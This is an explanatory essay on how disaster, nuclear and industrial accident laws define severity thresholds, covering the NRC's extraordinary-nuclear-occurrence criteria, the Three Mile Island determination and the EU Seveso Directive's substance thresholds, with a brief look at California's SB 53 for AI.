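# Event-based severity thresholds in disaster, nuclear and industrial accident law, and their fit to AI harms

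## What a severity threshold is and what counts as an event

An event-based severity threshold is a legal test that is met only when a single event causes, or could cause, harm above a stated level. Public aid, compensation for victims and the duties of companies can all depend on whether an event meets the test. Such tests appear in laws on natural disasters, nuclear power and hazardous industry, and in 2025 California included one in a statute on artificial intelligence.

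Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant kills 60 people in a day, while pollution that another factory emits every working day, by design, kills 60 of its neighbours over ten years. Many laws would count only the explosion as a catastrophe.

The wording of the statutes explains much of this. They are triggered by an "event", an "occurrence" or an "incident", and officials compare the harm from each one with the threshold separately. For the chemical plant, they compare 60 deaths. The factory's 60 deaths result from about 2,500 days of emissions, at 250 working days a year, so an average day accounts for about 0.024 of a death, which is below any threshold a legislator would consider writing. To count all 60 deaths, someone would first have to add the days together. Adding harms together across victims, places, substances or time before comparing them with a threshold is called aggregation.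 An event-based test allows aggregation across the victims of one event, but generally no further.

The factory's emissions are also routine. In *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, a part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes one half of its accident test as a way to be sure that "something untoward and unexpected has in fact taken place". Emissions from a chimney that works as designed are neither untoward nor unexpected. An explosion is also harder for a community to cope with. One that kills 60 people will probably injure many more, who will all reach the same hospitals on the same afternoon, while six deaths a year barely affect the health service. US disaster declarations respond to incidents that overwhelm state and local governments, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster*.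 The drafters of these laws had a different kind of loss in mind from the factory's ten-year toll, though that toll is no smaller a loss.

### The four parts of a threshold

Every event-based severity threshold has four parts: an event, a measure of severity, an authority that decides whether the event meets it, and a consequence of that decision.

Most of the examples come from four laws. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents, victims gain an advantage in court once federal officials find that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" (ENO), which the U.S. Code defines in its *Definitions* for atomic energy. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), commonly called the Seveso Directive after the Italian town that suffered a chemical release in 1976, requires operators of sites with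 dangerous substances to guard against "major accidents". The *Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act* lets the President declare a "major disaster" and send federal aid. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires companies that train AI models with very large amounts of computing power to manage and report on the risk of mass casualties or huge property losses from a "single incident".

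An event happens at an identifiable place and over an identifiable period. UNDRR's *Hazardous event* (2017), from the UN's disaster agency, similarly defines a hazardous event as a hazard that occurs in a particular place during a particular time. A tank of chlorine is a hazard for as long as it stands in the yard, and an event occurs on the morning a valve fails and the gas crosses the fence. The period can be longer than a morning. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts international law, wrote "event or series of events" into its articles on disasters (reproduced in ILA American Branch, 2023), and the US nuclear rule likewise allows an event to consist of several related happenings.

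Drafters can also restrict the kind of event. The Stafford Act covers natural catastrophes such as hurricanes, earthquakes and droughts, and any fire, flood or explosion regardless of cause. A human-made disaster without a fire, flood or explosion therefore has trouble qualifying, however many people it kills. It was also unclear whether a natural outbreak of disease qualifies, so the Congressional Research Service devoted its report on pandemics to that question.

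A severity threshold covers only events that reach a given level of severity, whereas a plain definition of an accident sets no minimum. Severity can be measured by deaths, injuries, financial loss, damaged land or the strain on responders. Some laws set a number, while others use a word such as "substantial" or "serious" and leave officials to interpret it. US nuclear law contains both a plain definition and a threshold. A "nuclear incident" is any occurrence in which the hazardous properties of nuclear material cause injury, disease, death or property damage, however small. An "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" (ENO) is an event that officials judge to have caused, or to be likely to cause, substantial damage beyond the site.

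Regulators choose a severity threshold so that they can administer a law, not because it marks a natural boundary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has explicitly said that its radiation criteria do not indicate any exposure at which biological damage begins. Somebody just below the threshold may be as badly hurt as somebody just above it.

A determination is the formal decision that an event has met the threshold, and it matters who makes it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Secretary of Energy decides for nuclear accidents, and Congress barred all courts from reviewing the decision. The President decides for major disasters. The Seveso Directive uses a less formal process, in which national governments compare each accident with a list of criteria and notify the European Commission of those that qualify. In California, the AI developer is usually the first to judge whether an event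 qualifies, because it must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, though members of the public may also submit reports. Reporting therefore depends partly on how the company interprets the definition.

Four consequences recur: easier compensation, a duty to report, public aid, and duties to prevent.

- Easier compensation follows an ENO determination, through a waiver of defenses. The defendant loses certain legal arguments, such as that it was not negligent, that would otherwise protect it. The victim must still sue, and the defendant may still dispute the injury, its cause and the sum of money.
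- A duty to report follows a major accident under the Seveso Directive, partly so that operators elsewhere can learn from it. California's incident reports are also meant to alert the authorities to emerging risks.
- Public aid follows a declaration under the Stafford Act.
- Duties to prevent apply before anything has gone wrong. Seveso operators must write a major-accident prevention policy and carry it out, and the largest AI developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

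Other law usually still applies to a harm that falls short of the threshold. Without an ENO determination, a person injured by radiation can still bring an ordinary lawsuit, but the defendant keeps all its defenses. How much the threshold matters therefore depends on how much meeting it changes the parties' legal positions, and this varies between regimes.

### Sudden or slow: the cause, the harm and the discovery

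The cause, the harm, and the discovery of the harm can each be sudden or slow, and the contrast between the explosion and the chimney does not separate them.

If a reactor releases radioactive material in one afternoon, the release is an event even though some of the cancers may appear twenty or thirty years later. The International Labour Organization's Convention 174 on major industrial accidents defines a major accident as a "sudden occurrence" that leads to serious danger, "whether immediate or delayed". EU legislators used the same pair of adjectives, and Congress allowed for nuclear damage that "will probably result". Under *Disaster*, an entry in UNDRR's official terminology, a chemical explosion is a sudden-onset disaster, and the effects of a disaster may last a long time.

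Slow harm from a sudden cause therefore counts in principle, but it is harder to prove. A severity measure that counts only harm appearing in the first weeks will miss nearly all the resulting cancers, and one branch of the nuclear test has such a cut-off. Even after an ENO determination, the defendant may argue that a particular cancer had another cause, which can be hard to rebut when the disease is common.

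Discovery can lag behind both the event and the harm. Suppose an underground tank ruptures and solvent reaches a town's wells within a week. People fall ill over the following year, but nobody finds the cause for another four years. The rupture is still an event, and investigators may be able to reconstruct its date. Late discovery mainly disrupts the procedure. EU governments must notify the Commission within a year of the accident, so the deadline would pass before anyone knew there was something to report. The deadline in SB 53 is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident, which works better for hidden harm but gives companies less reason to look for it.

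The opposite combination, sudden news of gradual emissions, causes more confusion. If an epidemiologist publishes a study of the factory town and the 60 deaths become front-page news overnight, the ten years of emissions still do not count as an event.

For these laws, gradual harm is harm that builds up from continuing or repeated causes and cannot be traced to a single event. One rough way to recognise it is to try filling in the official paperwork. An EU government reporting a major accident must give its date, time and place. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lacks the information to decide on an alleged event, it publishes a notice with the date and place and asks for evidence. California's reports must include the date of the incident. The owners of the ruptured tank could eventually give a date, but the harm from the chimney has 2,500 possible dates and no single correct one.

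Sudden and gradual events are hard to separate because most sudden accidents have a slow history. A pipe corrodes for years before it bursts, or a town spreads across a flood plain over generations. UNDRR allows for this in its definition, which attributes disasters to hazardous events interacting with conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity. If every contributing condition counted as part of the cause, hardly any event would be sudden. EU law deals with this problem by focusing on the loss of control, and its definition of a major accident requires that the event result from "uncontrolled developments" at a site.

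Some cases are still hard to classify. A leak that an operator fails to stop for eight months is uncontrolled but not sudden. It might meet the EU definition, which does not contain the word "sudden", but fail the one in Convention 174, which does. UNDRR lists drought as a slow-onset disaster, together with desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease, but the Stafford Act lists it beside tornadoes and tidal waves, so Congress evidently did not think that a disaster had to be quick. Unlike the chimney, a drought does at least have a region and a rough beginning, and it departs from normal conditions.

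### Thresholds before and after the harm

Officials may apply a threshold to harm that has already happened or to harm that somebody foresees. The President's declaration of a major disaster and the EU's accident notifications concern harm that has already happened. In these cases, officials largely count what the event did. The count may be incomplete, or officials may disagree about what belongs in it, but more evidence usually helps.

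An advance threshold applies before any accident, when there is no harm to count, so drafters need a substitute. Under the Seveso Directive, an operator's duties begin when the dangerous substances present or expected on its site reach a listed amount. The duties increase at a higher amount, and only operators above that amount must describe possible accident scenarios in a safety report. Convention 174 has a "threshold quantity" that works similarly. Using quantity as a substitute for severity means that nobody has to estimate a death toll before the duties start. Because quantity can be a poor guide to severity, the European Commission can propose to exclude a substance from the directive if it is impossible in practice for it to cause a major accident.

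California's statute combines a substitute measure with a forecast. Computing power determines which developers it covers, much as tonnage does for chemical sites. Those developers must then assess any "foreseeable and material risk" that their model will contribute to harm above a stated level. They have to imagine an incident and judge its likelihood and size, and if it never happens, no one can be sure whether the judgement was sound. The forecast harm must also arise from a single incident. Under that wording, a developer who foresaw thousands of separate small harms in different places would not have foreseen a catastrophic risk, even if the total was enormous.

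Some decisions fall between the two, when an event is under way but the harm has not yet occurred. Under the definitions on FEMA's *Stafford Act* page, an "emergency" includes occasions when federal help is needed to avert a threatened catastrophe, though it brings more limited aid than a major disaster. Seveso operators must put their emergency plans into effect once an uncontrolled event could reasonably be expected to lead to a major accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may base an ENO determination on damage it expects, but only if radioactive material or radiation has already reached the area outside the site. Danger inside the plant is not enough, however serious it becomes.

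## The extraordinary nuclear occurrence test and its use at Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident caused alarm throughout the country, but very little radiation reached the plant's neighbours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether the accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), and almost thirteen months later it decided that it was not. Its test came from a 1966 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act.

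### Insurance and the cap on liability

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the general view was that a commercial nuclear industry would need limits on the accident liability of electric utilities and reactor suppliers. The act requires reactor owners to have money available to compensate members of the public harmed by an accident, and in return it caps their liability for each nuclear incident.

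The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the compensation figures as of February 2025. The owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for the site, the most that insurers will sell. If an incident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large US reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5 percent surcharge that the act allows. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the act names no source for it. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full contributions would take about seven years.

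In 2024 Congress gave the NRC another 40 years, until the end of 2065, to bring newly licensed reactors into this system. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy because it spares reactor owners the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that the system assures victims a source of money, which ordinary litigation might not provide or might provide more slowly.

The cap applies to each incident, so the sum available depends partly on how officials count incidents. In 2011 three reactors at the Fukushima plant in Japan released radioactive material at the same time. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for a similar accident at an American site, since reactor owners would contribute separately for each of the three reactors. Media reports put the public's losses from Fukushima above $90 billion.

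In 1979 the limit for one incident was much smaller, at $560 million. Insurers covered the first $140 million, the owners of 67 large reactors would have contributed up to $5 million per reactor, and the federal government guaranteed the last $85 million.

### What a determination changes for a victim

The insurance and the cap apply to every nuclear incident, large or small. The 1966 amendment addressed how long a victim might have to fight for compensation.

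In the notice that opened the Three Mile Island inquiry, the NRC (1979) described Congress's concerns about lawsuits after a major accident. Many valid claims might sit in state courts for years. In some states, the time limit for suing could start before victims could have discovered their injuries, so they might lose the right to sue before knowing they were hurt. Victims in some states might also have to prove negligence, which would be hard for neighbours of the plant because the utility would hold nearly all the records.

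Members of Congress did not want to replace state law with a federal law of nuclear accidents, so they had the NRC require reactor owners and their insurers to agree by contract to waive certain defenses in advance. The insurers feared a wave of nuisance suits after trivial releases. They argued that state courts could handle minor accidents, which do not require quick, massive payments. Congress met the objection by limiting the waivers to extraordinary nuclear occurrences. The severity threshold was therefore a concession to insurers and had little to do with any general theory of catastrophe.

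The waiver covers more than negligence. After an ENO determination, a defendant also cannot argue that the victim was careless or knowingly accepted the risk, or claim the legal immunity that some states give to charities and public bodies. It cannot rely on a state's time limit if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Under the law in force in 1979, this last waiver expired twenty years after the incident, before some cancers appear, although a state with a longer time limit could still apply its own.

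The waiver leaves the victim to prove injury, cause and loss, so it helps some people much more than others. A dairy farmer who has to pour away his milk because radioactive iodine has fallen on his pasture can easily show his loss and its cause, and the waiver removes the only remaining issue, which is fault. A neighbour who develops thyroid cancer nine years later gets the same waiver but still has to prove the cause, which may be the hardest part of her case.

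People can receive money without an ENO determination. Insurers may settle claims after any nuclear incident, and the 1966 amendment let the NRC make emergency payments without asking victims to sign away their rights.

### The two criteria

An extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) must meet both criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations. Criterion I concerns the release of radioactive material or radiation, and Criterion II concerns the damage. Both apply to "an event comprised of one or more related happenings". The regulators did not define "related" or limit how long the happenings may last. If a pump failure causes a valve to stick two days later, the releases from both presumably belong to one event. Two unconnected leaks at the same plant in the same year would be two events, and each would have to meet both criteria separately.

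Under Criterion I, the Commission can find that a release was substantial because of the dose to people or because of contamination on the ground. It measures doses in rems, a unit of radiation adjusted for biological effect. The dose is high enough if someone off the site received, could have received or might still receive more than one of these amounts:

- 20 rem to the whole body or the bone marrow
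- 30 rem to the thyroid or most other organs
- 60 rem to the skin

The Commission adds the dose from radiation outside the body to the dose from radioactive material that people might take in with air, water or food. No one has to have received this dose, because the words "could have been" allow officials to estimate it for a hypothetical person in a place where nobody was.

The contamination test requires radioactive material to have settled on at least 100 square metres of land off the site, at levels above those listed in a table. The levels are ten times higher for adjoining land that the reactor owner owns or leases. The test sets no minimum area for transport accidents.

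The regulators deliberately set these figures far above the limits for normal operation. Those limits include a large safety margin, so a plant can exceed them without being likely to injure anyone. Twenty rem is four times the annual US limit for nuclear workers, but well below the roughly 100 rads (about 100 rem for this kind of radiation) that the NRC associates with symptoms of radiation sickness. A release can therefore meet Criterion I without making anybody ill.

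For Criterion II, the Commission can find substantial damage on any of three grounds:

- Five or more people off the site have died or gone into hospital within 30 days of the event, and there is objective clinical evidence that the nuclear material injured them.
- One person has lost, or will probably lose, $2.5 million or more, or the losses of everyone together come to $5 million or more.
- Fifty or more people have each lost, or will probably lose, $5,000 or more, and the losses together come to $1 million or more.

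The last ground covers accidents that do moderate harm to many people. Fifty people who each lose exactly $5,000 lose only $250,000 in total, so reaching the $1 million minimum takes 200 such people, or fewer people with larger losses. If total losses pass $5 million, the Commission does not need to count the people affected.

When officials add up losses, they count the cost of bringing property back into use, the loss of its use, the value of property not worth restoring, and the cost of appropriate protective measures such as evacuation, but not medical costs. A cancer that appears ten years after the accident therefore falls outside all three grounds, because it comes too late for the 30-day count and is neither a property loss nor an evacuation cost. The statute covers substantial damages "to persons", which could easily include likely future cancers, so the regulators chose a narrower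 list than they had to.

This gap would rarely matter after a big accident, because a release large enough to cause many cancers would usually also contaminate land or drive people from their homes. It could matter if radioactive gas drifted over a town at night, left little on the ground, and nobody knew in time to evacuate. There would then be almost no loss to count, even if doctors expected dozens of cancers.

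Regulators have never adjusted the dollar figures, which date from 1968. Consumer prices have risen roughly ninefold since then, so $5 million is now a much smaller loss than it was when they set the figure. The contributions that reactor owners owe after an accident, by contrast, are adjusted for inflation every five years. Inflation does not affect the 20 rem dose threshold, so as the damage criterion becomes easier to meet, the outcome increasingly depends on the release criterion.

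The NRC can begin a determination itself, or an affected person, the reactor owner or an insurer can petition for one. If the Commission does not expect to have enough information within seven days of hearing about an event, it publishes a request for evidence. If it makes no determination within 90 days of that publication and has not published an extension, the event counts as not extraordinary, so delay favours the defendant.

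### How the NRC applied the test to Three Mile Island

The Commission announced on 20 July 1979, nearly four months after the accident, that it would make a determination, although nobody had yet petitioned for one. It said that the accident was the most serious so far at a licensed US plant, and that the courts in which residents were already suing would need to know whether the waivers applied. On 21 October, ninety days after the notice was published, a panel of NRC staff was still collecting data. The panel held a hearing on 21 November in Harrisburg, the state capital, where seven people spoke, and it reported on 31 December. The Commission accepted the panel's findings the following April, in the NRC's *Determination* (1980).

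The panel dated the accident from 28 March to 9 May 1979, because by 9 May all discharges from the reactor had fallen within the limits for normal operation. Any later release above those limits would be a separate nuclear incident. The Commission agreed, noting that operators would by 9 May have brought the reactor to cold shutdown, the state in which it is safely cool.

The panel was fairly generous to the residents in adding up releases over the whole 43 days instead of counting only the worst day. But any release during the clean-up would have to meet the criteria without the earlier ones. Lawyers for residents who had brought class actions wanted the Commission to wait until no more releases were possible. The Commission strongly disagreed in the Federal Register (1980). Cleaning the reactor could take several more years, and Congress had wanted a quick decision, which was a major reason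 it had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

So the end date depended partly on the physical state of the reactor and partly on the need to finish the case. Doses at Three Mile Island were so low that later releases probably could not have changed the result. The rule would matter much more after an accident with doses close to the threshold. Three releases that each gave a neighbour 8 rem would total 24 rem, but none would meet the 20 rem criterion on its own.

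The highest dose that any actual person received was probably about 75 millirem, or 0.075 rem. Criterion I requires a whole-body dose of more than 20 rem, roughly 270 times as much. The average American receives about 300 millirem from natural sources every year.

The criterion also covers doses that people could have received, so the panel calculated doses for hypothetical people. In one calculation, they stood at the points with the highest recorded doses, although nobody is known to have been there. In another, a person stayed outdoors at the worst spots just off the site throughout the releases. In the most extreme calculation, the person always knew where the radiation was highest and could move there. The panel then added an allowance for measurement error at a confidence level of 99.9 percent. It also did not correct the readings from its dosimeters, which were known to read between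 1.2 and 2.2 times too high for this radiation.

The estimated doses to the hypothetical people were still below the criterion levels. The panel calculated them in two ways, from the amount of material the reactor had released and from instrument readings. The estimates based on releases were between a quarter and a twenty-fifth of the criterion levels. Those based on readings were about 1.4 rem to the whole body, a factor of 14 below the criterion, and about 9 rem to the skin, a factor of 6.6 below. The highest estimate of ground contamination was about a sixth of the criterion level, and most were far lower.

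The Commission decided to treat the numbers as a guide to the meaning of "substantial" rather than as rigid lines, because there is always some error in measuring radiation. An event would meet the criterion if a reasonable scenario gave doses in the tens of rems, but not if only an extreme scenario did.

The residents' lawyers proposed their own extreme scenario, in which a small child at the site boundary was always downwind of the plant during the weeks of iodine releases. They claimed that the child's thyroid dose would meet the criterion. The panel found it "inconceivable" that an infant had been anywhere near the boundary, and the Commission refused to use the scenario even as an upper limit.

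There is some logic to this, although it looks inconsistent with the Commission's reliance on an adult whose movements were just as impossible. If a person with an impossibly high exposure stays below the threshold, no real person can have crossed it, but a result above the threshold doesn't show that any real person did. For children's thyroids, however, the Commission no longer had a calculation that ruled out a substantial dose under every assumption, so it was relying on its judgement about where infants had been. That judgement seems sound, since an infant is unlikely to have stayed beside the power station fence for six weeks.

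The lawyers also asked the Commission to use the methods of the "Heidelberg Report", a University of Heidelberg study that gave much higher estimates of the radiation people take in with food. NRC staff thought these estimates were 10 to 10,000 times too high compared with the NRC's own values or with measurements near working reactors. People living near Three Mile Island had received their doses mainly from external radiation and inhaled iodine, so a different estimate for food would have changed little.

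Commissioner Gilinsky thought the criteria reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable radiation doses. The Commission as a whole also had reservations about the criteria and about the definition Congress had written, and it conceded that in ordinary language the accident had certainly been extraordinary.

### The damage that the Commission did not count

The Commission made no finding on Criterion II, the damage criterion. An ENO has to meet both criteria, so the failure on Criterion I was enough to rule one out. The staff panel had reported in its published notice that there was not enough information for a definitive finding on damage either way. Saltzman (1980), the head of the NRC's antitrust and indemnity group, sent that notice to a member of Congress.

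The regulators who wrote the criteria in 1968 thought they had set the release levels so low that an accident was extremely unlikely to cause substantial damage without exceeding them. The accident at Three Mile Island caused damage without a release that large. The Governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave, and many other people left without being advised to. The panel pointed out that an even worse accident inside a plant could lead to a widespread evacuation and still release little radiation.

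It was also unclear which losses counted. Residents were suing over mental suffering, falling property values and lost business. The Commission thought it far from clear that Congress had meant to include losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation. It understood the 1966 law to be about sudden releases, after which officials can quickly estimate the immediate losses. Three Mile Island was instead a long accident that caused anxiety and some evacuation.

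Many of the residents' losses came from the danger of a large release that never happened. Families had good reason to leave that spring, because neither they nor the authorities could be sure what the reactor would do next. Under the two criteria, the Commission considers how much radiation actually escaped, so it cannot count losses caused by that uncertainty unless a substantial release also occurred.

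By 2000, payments for damages and expenses had passed $70 million, mostly because of evacuation, according to the NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000). That is fourteen times the $5 million threshold in Criterion II. The regulation may exclude some of these payments, but it would have to exclude more than nine-tenths of them for the total to fall below the threshold. In 1979 the staff had thought only that such losses might reach $5 million if officials defined them broadly. In hindsight, the accident very probably met the damage criterion and failed only the release criterion.

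The lack of an ENO determination may have made little difference to the evacuees, because insurers had begun compensating families for the cost of leaving before the NRC opened its inquiry. It did hurt residents who sued over illness, but with doses this low, their bigger obstacle was probably proving that radiation had made them ill.

### The attempt to change the criteria

On 24 July 1979, four days after the NRC announced its inquiry, the litigation group and Critical Mass Energy Project of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, filed a petition for five residents of Middletown, a town near the plant. They asked the Commission to declare the accident an ENO and, whatever it decided, to change its criteria. In a letter of October 2000, the NRC quoted the petition's request for criteria "more in line with the clear intent of Congress".

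The petitioners argued that Congress had wanted to separate serious accidents from events in which nothing unusual had happened, and that Three Mile Island was obviously a serious accident. They cited the evacuation and its effect on local businesses, the large early payments, the lawsuits and the releases of radiation.

In April 1985 the Commission, having identified several problems with the existing criteria, proposed three alternative sets. Doctors had no conclusive test for radiation injury, partly because stress can produce similar symptoms. Officials could not estimate financial losses quickly and accurately. The dose levels in the criteria were higher than those the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to guide emergency measures such as evacuation. When Congress passed the 1966 amendment, most people had expected a reactor accident to be a catastrophe that quickly released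 a great deal of radioactive material, but Three Mile Island suggested that a slower accident could also be bad enough to deserve the waivers.

| | Substantial release | Substantial damage |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria since 1968 | More than 20 rem to the whole body, received or possible | Five deaths or hospital cases within 30 days, or financial losses above the 1968 figures |
| Option 1 | More than 5 rem that someone off the site has received or probably will receive | A dose of about 100 rads to five or more people, or effects that officials can count quickly, such as the number of people evacuated or unemployed |
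| Option 2 | More than 5 rem that someone at or near the site boundary received or could have received during the accident | A collective dose of 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles, or the same quickly countable effects |
| Option 3 | More than 10 rads in the air over any 24 hours, or contamination that makes property unfit for normal use | No separate test |

The collective dose in Option 2 is the sum of everyone's individual doses. A million people who each received 0.1 rem would feel nothing, but their collective dose would be 100,000 person-rem. Radiation-protection bodies commonly assume about five fatal cancers for every 10,000 person-rem, which implies roughly 50 deaths over the following decades. Option 2 was the only proposal with a measure of harm that could reflect delayed cancers, though it would still have counted only the doses from a single accident.

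Probably none of the options would have made Three Mile Island an ENO. The panel's most extreme whole-body estimate from instrument readings was about 1.4 rem, still below 5 rem, and the dose to the most exposed real person was nearly 70 times below 5 rem. Option 3 would have been worse for slow accidents in one respect, because officials would have measured the dose over a single day, whereas the panel added up 43 days at Three Mile Island.

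The Commission received 27 letters about the proposals, and no option had much more support than the others. Ten letters took a position on whether to change the criteria at all. State agencies in Illinois and Mississippi supported a change, while eight letters on behalf of about 21 organisations opposed it, including one from a law firm that represented nine power companies. Several opponents argued that the criteria were sound and that the NRC had found them hard to apply because the accident had not been serious enough to meet them. Others objected that a limit of 5 rem was close to doses the rules already permitted, so the waivers might apply to events that were not exceptional.

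In October 2000 the NRC withdrew the proposals and denied the petition. It now thought that experts could estimate financial losses soon enough, and it noted that a congressional committee had expected the ENO test to be complicated when approving it in 1966. It also decided that the EPA's dose levels, which authorities use to decide when to protect people, were irrelevant to when a defendant should lose its defenses. Option 3 was also legally flawed, because Congress had required findings on both the release and the damage, and Option 3 would have let the Commission declare an ENO without any damage.

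The objection to Option 3 is convincing, because the statute clearly requires two findings. The case against a lower dose is weaker. Congress left it to the Commission to decide what "substantial" means, so 5 rem would probably have been as lawful as 20. The Commission's preference for 20 was a policy choice about how rare the waivers should be. *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (Travers, 2000), the staff paper that recommended the withdrawal, repeated that Congress had pictured an accident with large releases in a short time. This had been a reason to reconsider the criteria in 1985, but by 2000 the NRC's main argument for leaving them alone was that they matched what Congress had intended.

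Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) appeared a week after the denial. James Riccio, a senior analyst there, said sarcastically that people near the plant who now had cancer would find the decision comforting. His colleague Wenonah Hauter accused the NRC of having been in denial about the accident from the start.

The NRC had already answered the complaint about delay in its notice and in the staff paper. It had ruled on the central request, to declare the accident an ENO, within nine months of receiving the petition. It considered the request to rewrite the criteria secondary and gave it low priority because it had limited resources and more urgent rules to write. This explanation is accurate, but it hardly accounts for the fifteen years between the proposals and their withdrawal.

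Riccio's point about cancer is harder to assess. An ENO determination would not have helped these residents prove that the accident caused their cancers, and the NRC's estimate of the highest dose suggests that most of them would have found this very difficult. The petitioners had a stronger case on the evacuation losses, which were large and obviously caused by the accident, and the release criterion was the only obstacle.

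The NRC has very probably never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence at a commercial reactor. Three Mile Island has produced more claims under the Price-Anderson Act than any other accident, and dozens of other reactor incidents have led only to smaller payments. If none of them qualified, the waivers have never taken effect, and nobody has been able to see whether they would get money to victims sooner.

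## When a chemical accident is a major accident under the EU's Seveso Directive

On 10 July 1976 a reaction ran out of control at a chemical factory near Seveso, in northern Italy. The factory made trichlorophenol, which is used in weedkillers and disinfectants, and the heat produced TCDD, the most toxic of the dioxins. Up to 30 kilograms of it escaped, according to *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins*, and the cloud reached an area where about 37,000 people lived. The release was a single event, but its effects emerged slowly. About 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease typical of dioxin exposure, and *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* dates the first cases to September. Doctors took blood samples soon after the accident, but laboratories could not measure dioxin in such small amounts of serum until 1988. Over 25 years,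 cancers of the blood and lymphatic system killed more people than expected in the two most contaminated zones, as *Cancer incidence in the population exposed to dioxin after the "Seveso accident"* reports. Total cancer deaths hardly differed from normal. *TCDD and cancer*, a review of the research, gives 42 in the worst zone against an expected 40.8, but only about 700 people lived there, too few to rule out a modest increase.

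European legislators passed the first Seveso Directive in 1982 and the current one in 2012. The current directive has two severity thresholds. The first is based on the quantity of dangerous substances at a site and triggers prevention duties. The second is based on an accident's consequences and triggers notification of the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

### What counts as a major accident

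The European Union defines a major accident as "an occurrence such as a major emission, fire, or explosion resulting from uncontrolled developments" during the operation of a site that the directive covers. The occurrence must involve at least one dangerous substance and lead to "serious danger to human health or the environment, immediate or delayed".

An accident can be major even if nobody is hurt, because danger is enough. If a large cloud of chlorine crosses an empty sports ground at night and disperses, that is probably a major accident. The definition also covers delayed danger, such as that from the release at Seveso.

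The directive's definition of a major accident contains no numerical threshold, so the operator and the national authority have to judge whether the danger was serious. That judgement alone triggers several duties. The operator must inform the authority as soon as practicable, provide data on the effects and explain how it will prevent a recurrence. The authority must investigate, make sure the operator takes any necessary remedial measures, and inform the people likely to be affected.

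The directive does not apply to military sites, radiation hazards, most mining and landfill, or the transport of chemicals outside the sites it covers. A chlorine leak from a lorry on the motorway is therefore not a major accident in the legal sense, however many people die, though the same leak inside a large chemical works may be. A factory's routine emissions are also excluded because they are under control, and a separate EU directive on industrial emissions covers them.

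### The quantities that trigger prevention duties

Annex I of the directive sets two quantities for most dangerous substances. A site becomes a lower-tier establishment at the smaller quantity and an upper-tier establishment at the larger. The annex names 48 substances or groups of substances and covers the rest by category, such as "acute toxic" or "flammable gases". The last column of this table gives 5 percent of the upper-tier quantity. A government must notify the Commission of a major accident involving at least that much.

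| Substance | Lower tier | Upper tier | 5 percent of upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol and other petroleum products | 2,500 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes | 1,250 tonnes |
| Ammonia | 50 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 10 tonnes | 25 tonnes | 1.25 tonnes |
| Phosgene | 300 kg | 750 kg | 37.5 kg |
| TCDD and similar dioxins | none | 1 kg | 50 g |

The Seveso factory kept no dioxin in stock, but the runaway reaction created and released up to 30 times the upper-tier quantity. The current directive allows for this by requiring operators to count any substance they could reasonably foresee being produced if they lost control of a process. If an overheated batch could foreseeably produce a kilogram of dioxin, the site is upper-tier even if it never stores any.

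Every covered operator must tell the authority what substances it holds and have a prevention policy. Upper-tier operators must also have a safety report and an emergency plan for the site, and must help the authorities plan for effects outside it. Inspectors normally have to visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. Governments must use their planning rules to keep suitable distances between these sites and homes. Some countries also limit how often an accident at these sites may kill many people at once.

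Authorities must stop a site from operating if its preventive measures are seriously deficient, even if it has never had an accident. Nine governments did so at a total of 67 sites between 2019 and 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

#### Adding substances together

A site can hold many substances, each just below its own threshold, and still be very dangerous. The drafters therefore included a summation rule for sites where no single substance reaches its threshold. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by the threshold for that substance and adds the results:

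q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the quantity on the site and Q is the threshold. The operator calculates the sum once with the lower-tier thresholds and once with the upper-tier ones. If either total is 1 or more, the duties for that tier apply.

A plant that holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia has too little of either gas alone to be a lower-tier site. But 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the plant has the lower-tier duties. For the upper tier, 6/25 + 25/200 is about 0.37, which is below 1, so the plant does not need a safety report.

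The operator must repeat the calculation for health, physical and environmental hazards, each time adding only substances that share that type of hazard. A plant with 200 kg of phosgene and 3 tonnes of hydrogen has two-thirds of the lower-tier quantity for phosgene and three-fifths of the quantity for hydrogen. These fractions total about 1.27, but the operator does not add them, because phosgene counts as a health hazard (it is toxic) and hydrogen as a physical one (it is flammable). The plant therefore stays outside the directive.

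The rule also counts only the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, "at any one time", and does not add up quantities over time. A factory might use 400 tonnes of chlorine a year, in 50 deliveries of 8 tonnes, and empty its tank before each delivery. It never holds more than 8 tonnes, so on its chlorine alone it has no duties under the directive. By contrast, a warehouse that keeps 12 tonnes of chlorine for ten years and never opens the cylinders is a lower-tier site throughout.

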